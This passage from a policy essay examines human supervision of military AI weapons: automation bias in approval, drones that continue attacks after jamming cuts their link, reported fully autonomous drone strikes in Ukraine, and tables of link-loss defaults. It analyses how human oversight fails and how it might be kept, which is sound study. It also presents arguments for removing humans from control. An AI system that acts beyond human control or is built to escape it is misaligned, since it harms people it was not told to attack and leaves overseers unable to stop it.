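The Pentagon has few people working on such rules. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

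### Evidence that an approval button cannot give

Later in September, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told its members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times, she doubted whether a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

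A record of approvals doesn't show whether she is right about a particular system. If an officer approves all 500 recommendations, the recommendations may all have been correct, or the officer may have stopped reading them. Finding out requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked at the hearing how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

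Mysyshyn wants tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system. It makes sense to run these tests early. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract. If a test at that stage found that operators needed 14 seconds to respond but had only 8, the government could easily act on the result. After delivery, an army might have to redesign the weapon or accept the risk.

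### Remedies and what they cost in time

The simplest remedy is to force a pause by making the machine or the person wait. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people using AI advice for non-military decisions. Some had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or make their own choice first. These designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least.

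A ten-second pause delays every attack by ten seconds, including justified ones. It would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer was likely to correct itself. How the pause ends matters just as much. In the F/A-18 case, the director's mistake would have been harmless if a ready launcher had still needed a separate order to fire.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, would generally have the machine wait for human consent unless there is almost no time. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, consider passive monitoring insufficient and want fixed points where people must review what the machine is doing. Both proposals are plausible, but neither paper includes test results. Both would also slow the machine somewhat, because they put a person back in the loop for consent or review.

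Adding a second supervisor may not make a wrong attack more likely to be stopped. Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had missed, and to follow its wrong instructions. If two supervisors each had a 28% chance of stopping a wrong attack, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would stop it 48% of the time (1 − 0.72²). But two people looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistake, much as the reviewers of the Minab target all relied on one old entry.

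A second person helps more if they have a different source of information. The battery that relayed the Patriot crew's messages had voice and data links to headquarters, and might have been able to tell the crew that the "missile" was a returning aircraft. Asking would have taken part of the minute the crew had. Giving each supervisor a separate veto takes no extra time, but it increases needless stops. If two supervisors each independently stop 5% of good attacks by mistake, together they stop almost 10%.

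Showing a system's uncertainty may help a supervisor notice its errors. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile, and a label such as "fits a missile, but also an aircraft with no IFF" might have made them hesitate. In a 2006 simulator study, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave some pilots a continuously updated estimate of how likely a decision aid was to be right about ice on the aircraft. These pilots stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability.

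Such a display takes a second or two to read and is only as reliable as the estimate it shows. An overconfident estimate, like those of the Air Force's targeting AI, would make a supervisor less careful. Cowen and Williams suggest a different warning, one that shows when automation is working unusually hard to compensate for a problem. An uncrewed boat with weed round its propeller, for example, may hold its speed by running the engine harder until it suddenly fails. Warning the operator about the extra effort before then gives them more time to think.

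**Practice with planted errors.** Airport security software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. In 2008, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues tried something similar with 24 people running a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those who had seen the automation fail in training checked its advice more thoroughly, although this did not remove the risk entirely. Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the automation had failed to report.

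This remedy takes training time but almost no time during an attack, which makes it the most attractive of the four for fast weapons. It would also give armies real figures to replace the invented 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. But the errors must be realistically rare, or supervisors will learn to expect one every few minutes. Planting them during live operations would be risky, because a supervisor might dismiss a real error as part of the exercise.

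### When there is no time to ask

Opponents of requiring human approval for each shot usually cite missile defence. Hawley, who criticises Patriot, accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to direct. Automation also worked against its intended targets in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Someone defending a base could reasonably argue that a veto with a 28% chance of working is better than no veto.

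A weak veto is worth having if supervisors rarely stop the system when it is right. In 2003, a veto that caught 28% of errors would have saved, on average, 0.56 of the two friendly aircraft that were lost. If the same supervisors had also wrongly stopped 5% of the nine correct engagements, they would have let through an average of 0.45 missiles. One missile can kill far more people than a fighter carries, so even a small rate of needless vetoes might have cancelled the benefit. In an attack by 100 missiles, the same 5% would let five through. A weak veto is most useful where friendly aircraft are common and missiles are few, as they were over Iraq, and it may do more harm than good in a mass attack.

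The argument from speed also covers fewer cases than its advocates suggest. It applies to a real ballistic missile, but the Tornado's crew died because their aircraft was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, and the operators had a minute to decide. Other air-defence systems could, like Aegis, use different defaults for different threats. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile, working IFF and safe corridors take no time during an engagement because people set them up beforehand.

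When the system has to fire first, a supervisor may still be able to veto the shot after launch. Patriot's operators, for example, could abort a missile in flight. To use the seconds before impact well, supervisors would need a clear alert that a missile has launched, an independent check on its target, and practice in aborting shots that their own system recommended.

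## What jamming, danger and exhaustion do to supervision in combat

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to judge one object. Drone operators in Ukraine often have less time, more to watch and a failing radio. Carey writes in his article for the Lieber Institute that approving each attack depends on a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. A supervisor on the loop needs them too, because stopping an attack requires someone to be watching, to give the order in time and to have a link that carries it.

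### Link, time and attention in Ukraine

The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces describes a belt about 25 km deep on each side of the front in which drones make movement close to suicidal. Other assessments put it at 15 to 20 km and widening. Jamming inside the belt routinely cuts operators off from their drones. Many attack drones therefore steer themselves through the last stretch, after an operator has picked a target and the drone has locked its camera on to it. Carey says that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact.

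A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. If a child walks up to the target in that time, the operator might just manage to break off the attack, but not if the screen has gone blank, because the operator won't see the child.

Operators have even less time to respond to incoming drones. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy them without a person approving each interception. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under preset rules.

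The same article reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate the targets and decide which deserve scarce munitions. The article raises the question of when validation becomes a fiction because exhausted analysts are approving targets they cannot re-examine. It says this has already happened in Gaza but gives no figures for how often it happens in Ukraine.

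RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* describes drones that unspool kilometres of optical fibre as they fly, which gives the operator a connection that jammers cannot cut. The fibre doesn't give the operator more time or attention, and its length limits the drone's range.

Carey goes too far in concluding that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. Human approval still works with a fibre-optic drone or in a quiet sector, and it is worth having there. It does harm when commanders rely on it instead of setting good limits, and then send the drone somewhere the link won't reach.

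### Abort, wait or continue

When a drone loses its link, it does whatever its designers and commander chose beforehand. They have three basic options:

| Setting | What the drone does | Military cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Breaks off and flies home or lands | One jammer can protect everything near it | The enemy follows the drone to its crew, or captures it |
| Wait | Circles until the link returns or the battery runs low | The target may leave, and the enemy has longer to shoot the drone down | The drone resumes its attack after the scene has changed |
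| Continue | Carries on with the mission, including attacks | Small, because jamming no longer stops the attack | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Armies can combine these responses. The order for the valley patrol, for example, required the drones to wait when they lost their link and abort if it had not returned within 60 seconds.

How dangerous it is for a weapon to continue after losing communications depends on who chose the target. The edition of Directive 3000.09 that the U.S. Department of Defense replaced in January 2023 prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost communications from selecting and attacking a target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under that rule, a drone that had locked on to a truck chosen by an operator could finish its attack, much like a fire-and-forget missile.

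Losing the link has a different effect when the software chooses the target. If an on-the-loop drone like those over the valley is set to continue without a link, nobody receives its 40-second warning, and it fires because nobody has objected. The software cannot distinguish a supervisor who agrees from one who is asleep or cut off, because none of them sends an objection. Control is therefore out-of-the-loop at the moment of attack, although the drone, its software and its orders have not changed.

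Designers could prevent this by having the drone start its countdown only after the supervisor's console confirms that the warning has arrived, and fire only if the connection holds until the countdown ends. A supervisor who stayed silent would then at least have had the chance to object. But the enemy could again stop every attack with a jammer, so commanders under pressure will be tempted to switch the check off.

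Carey quotes a British armed forces minister who argued that there "must be a human in the loop" but that it must also be possible to "take the human out of the loop when required". A drone that keeps operating after losing its link is one way to do both, but an enemy who jams the link then decides when the human is taken out.

### A link that works 90% of the time

A high average link time doesn't guarantee that a supervisor can stop an attack. Suppose a drone has a working link for 18 minutes of a 20-minute sortie. The enemy has put a jammer beside the depot it wants to protect, so the drone loses its link for the two minutes just before the attack, which include the entire 40-second veto window. If this happens on every sortie, the supervisor can't stop any of the attacks, even though the maker can truthfully report a link time of 90%.

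Another drone might fly through jamming for half its route and regain its link for the final ten minutes. Its average link uptime is only 50%, yet its supervisor could stop every attack. Average uptime would be a fair guide if links failed at random, but enemies place jammers where they matter most. A commander should instead ask for the share of veto windows in which the link worked throughout.

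In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen uncrewed vessels drifting off California and halted a US Navy test for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026). Futurism notes that Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%. An hour's outage is compatible with that figure, since 0.1% of a year is nearly nine hours, but the average doesn't show that all the boats would lose contact at once.

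Waiting did the Navy little harm because nobody was shooting at the boats. Two dozen motionless boats near an enemy coast would be easy targets, though they would not attack anyone by mistake.

### Ten drones that cut their own link

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had once tested drones in an attack with their communications link deliberately cut. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked with no human involvement in the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that the drones had instructions to destroy everything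 they encountered and that two Russian soldiers died.

The claim that the drones killed the soldiers is an inference, because the drones sent nothing back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* says the evidence came from piloted drones that flew over afterwards. Pictures of two bodies would show that soldiers had died there, but on a front full of artillery and other drones, the pictures would be weaker evidence of what killed them.

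Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal says it is unlikely to do so. Officially, Ukraine has no systems in service that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and wants Ukraine's restrictions loosened, so he has an interest in showing that such weapons work. His account may still be true, but records from the drones or a second witness would make it more convincing.

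If Kokhanovskyy is right, the people who launched the drones made all their decisions when they chose the place and time. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist. Choosing the place well may be enough to protect civilians if they have all left the area. But it doesn't protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the law forbids attacking them.

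### A Russian drone without an antenna

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had complete control of the drone that killed them. Its account, summarised by Meduza (2026), is based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks on the city.

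They had several reasons for thinking the drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code showing what kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

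The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that an operator sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact target. The software had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before it reached them.

A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could call the drone off by radio. It doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code is better evidence, but Ukrainian experts examined it, and Ukraine is at war with the country it accuses. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but this doesn't show what they were doing. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones, but the one that killed the three people does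 not appear in the article.

Semafor therefore reports that experts "believe" the deaths are the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies is firmer, calling the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Even if the investigators are right about everything, a person made the most serious decision by sending a drone to a petrol station in a city. An operator who wanted to hit the station would not have vetoed the strike. The case is therefore strong evidence that armies are willing to give up the power to stop a weapon, but weaker evidence that decisions made by software killed the three civilians.

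Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says Ukraine is also testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza says no deaths from those tests had been reported as of August. Ukraine's tests are hard to reconcile with its official position, unless that position covers only weapons in regular service.

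### Hunted crews and half-empty units

Leaving out the antenna also protects the people who launch the drone. Supervising a drone requires a radio link, which the enemy can trace to find and kill the operator. Russia's elite drone organisation, Rubicon, specialises in this kind of tracing. Since February 2025, its units have systematically hunted Ukrainian operators well behind the front.

The most striking figure for their effect comes from Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who told RFE/RL that one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one location in a single week. The figure is secondhand, covers only one brigade's worst week, and doesn't separate the dead from the wounded. A battalion commander from Ukraine's 93rd Brigade also said, in a CNN report carried by ABC17 News, that his unit had lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas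 and communications equipment within a week.

Ukraine also has trouble replacing the people it loses. Fedorov disclosed on taking office that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. The Cipher Brief puts frontline units at 50–60% of their authorised strength, with some as low as 30%. Wounded soldiers wait between 24 and 72 hours for evacuation. An American veteran fighting there said a friend lost a leg because of the delay, from a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat.

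Shortages like these tire supervisors. If a full-strength unit can staff its screens with eight-hour shifts, the same unit at 55% strength needs each person to work about 14 and a half hours a day. In Mackworth's experiments, people watching a dial missed more signals after half an hour.

All this is a strong reason to get people away from the front, but a weaker one to let machines choose targets, because remote control can also remove people from danger.

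### The robot that held a crossroads for 45 days

Ukraine's best-known ground robot is remotely controlled. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps as saying that a Droid TW 12.7 armed with a machine gun had defended a key intersection for 45 days without the loss of a Ukrainian life. Drones overhead watched for Russian soldiers. Once they had confirmed a threat, an operator about 10 km away fired the gun, so a human was in the loop for firing.

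The robot probably did not stand at the crossroads for 45 days without a break. United24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drone With Machine Gun Defends Frontline Position Solo* says the unit deployed it to the sector daily. The Cipher Brief describes several robots, which crews reloaded every 48 hours. The accounts disagree on whether this happened in the summer or late in 2025, and they all seem to depend on the corps's statements about its own success.

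The result is still impressive, because infantry would otherwise have had to hold the position. But the operation needed aerial surveillance and a skilled operator as well as the robot. Ukrainian officials say there is never enough battery charge or ammunition, and that driving a ground robot is much harder than flying a drone because there are many more obstacles.

The operator was also in danger, since ten kilometres from the robot is well inside a 25-km belt. Fedorov wanted operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country, which would be much safer but would require longer links with more places to fail.

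Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, believes units that actively use ground robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. The Lowy Institute, which reports this forecast, also quotes Fedorov's figure of more than 7,000 ground-robot missions in one month. Many ground-robot missions carry supplies, so the figure shows that robots can spare soldiers dangerous journeys, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can hold trenches.

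### Disagreement among Ukrainians

Fedorov has been the most prominent advocate of going further. President Zelensky dismissed him on 17 July 2026, after six months in which he clashed with senior officers. In a Washington Post interview that Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA* reprints in Spanish, he said his greatest worry was that Russia would be first to build fully autonomous drones without communication links. He wants Ukraine to build them before Russia does and regulate them afterwards. According to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, he also told The New York Times that sensors, automated gun turrets and drones could replace most frontline infantry.

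The Zaporizhzhia attack makes his worry look reasonable. But a country that waits for the advantage before it regulates may never regulate, because its enemy could catch up every few months.

Other Ukrainians doubt that the machines are ready, or think people should make some decisions regardless. The Bulgarian site Dnes.bg, relaying a May 2026 New York Times profile of Fedorov, says some commanders think the idea of a quick move to uncrewed fighting is detached from the reality of muddy trenches. An officer quoted by Washington Technology insisted that everything in war "must be controlled and coordinated by a soldier". The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska cited the children and elderly people who still live where Ukrainian forces are fighting.

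Some people who build these weapons are also uneasy about them. Nazar Bihun, a physicist who writes targeting software, said "I think we've created a monster" and was not sure where it would lead, according to online.ua's *"A monster has been created"*. A Ukrainian commander told The New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia drone was a risk for the whole world.

Assessments of AI against camouflage also differ. The Times profile says AI is currently most useful for recognising targets, such as a camouflaged tank in a forest that a drone pilot might miss. Areej, writing in Homeland Security News Wire, lists camouflage among the ways an enemy can distort what an AI system observes. Both can be right. If software wrongly tells a pilot that a woodpile is a tank, the pilot loses a few seconds checking. If the drone has no link to its pilot, nobody checks, and it attacks the woodpile or whoever is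 standing beside it. Camouflage is therefore a much better argument against unsupervised attack than against software that helps pilots search.

### A tired platoon leader in Afghanistan

A fair judgement of these machines has to compare them with the people who would otherwise decide, who are often exhausted and under fire. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes making a decision in those conditions. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight that would last twenty-seven. The Rangers had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and already had several casualties.

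Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos heard a panicked radio call and immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

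Ramos thinks AI could have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but that letting it make the decision would be a mistake. In his view, software compares patterns and doesn't judge. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to work out which. Ramos cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among those who think more data and computing power will close this gap, but argues that some problems can't be solved that way.

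His own story only partly supports that reply. He had the context and the judgement, but every report was misleading. A machine given the same reports would probably have recommended firing too. A reliable display of each Ranger's position might have prevented the shooting without replacing anyone's judgement.

The story is better evidence for keeping a link. After the mistake, someone on the radio could order the platoon to stop. If a drone without an antenna had opened fire on the same Rangers, the people who received their call could not have stopped the drone.

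Being expendable gives machines one real advantage over soldiers under fire. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a window because waiting could be fatal, whereas a robot can wait and risk only itself. This is a good argument for sending robots into dangerous places, but a remote-controlled robot has the same advantage.

Drones with a lower error rate than tired soldiers could still do more harm, because they could make far more attacks. Suppose tired soldiers attack wrongly in 4% of doubtful encounters and drones in 2%. Ten soldiers with five such encounters each in a night would make two wrong attacks on average. If the army replaced them with 200 drones that also had five each, the drones would make 20. A fair trial would therefore test soldiers who have been awake for twenty hours and drones with jammed links, and count wrong attacks per operation as well as per decision.

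### Where supervision holds up best

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in structured airspace and on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. His line falls between those settings and close combat on the ground. The Cipher Brief divides tasks instead, keeping approval by a person for slow decisions with high stakes and supervised autonomy for fast defence against many attackers. Putting the two together gives a rough order:

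| Setting | Link | Time | Who could be hit by mistake | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence of a ship or base | Usually good, since the crew is nearby | Seconds | Friendly or civilian aircraft | Fire under preset rules, with a person able to abort |
| Open sea | Can fail for an hour | Often minutes or more | Merchant and fishing crews | Wait or ask |
| Trenches | Often jammed | Seconds near the target | Friendly troops, the wounded, people surrendering, remaining civilians | A person picks the target and the drone may finish the attack |
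| Towns | Jamming and buildings both interfere | Seconds | Civilians almost anywhere | A person approves, and the drone aborts if it loses its link |

In missile defence, supervisors keep their link to the system but have little time to intervene. They can still choose the mode, watch the system and try to abort a shot. They may need to abort one because the sky can be crowded with friendly aircraft, as it was when Patriot was used in 2003.

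At sea, where the link may also disappear, losing it is often less of a problem, because ships move slowly and a boat that waits for new orders usually endangers nobody. But if missiles are already on their way, the boat needs the rules for missile defence.

Trench warfare makes all three requirements of supervision hard to meet. Letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen defeats most jamming and gives up only the last few seconds of control. Letting drones find and attack targets by themselves in the trenches, as Kokhanovskyy describes, depends on the launch crew knowing that no protected people are in the area. Carey's autonomy maps could record that information, but they would be reliable only while it remained true.

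How much autonomy is acceptable depends on the task as well as the place. A drone carrying water to a trench can continue without a link, since the worst likely outcome is a lost load. The same is true of most reconnaissance. An army can therefore allow a great deal of autonomy near the front without extending it to the choice of whom to attack.

Towns have poor links and short warning times, and they also hold the people who most need a supervisor's protection. A drone that aborts an attack there will sometimes let a real target escape. If an army cannot accept that, it can send a fibre-optic drone or wait until the target leaves town.
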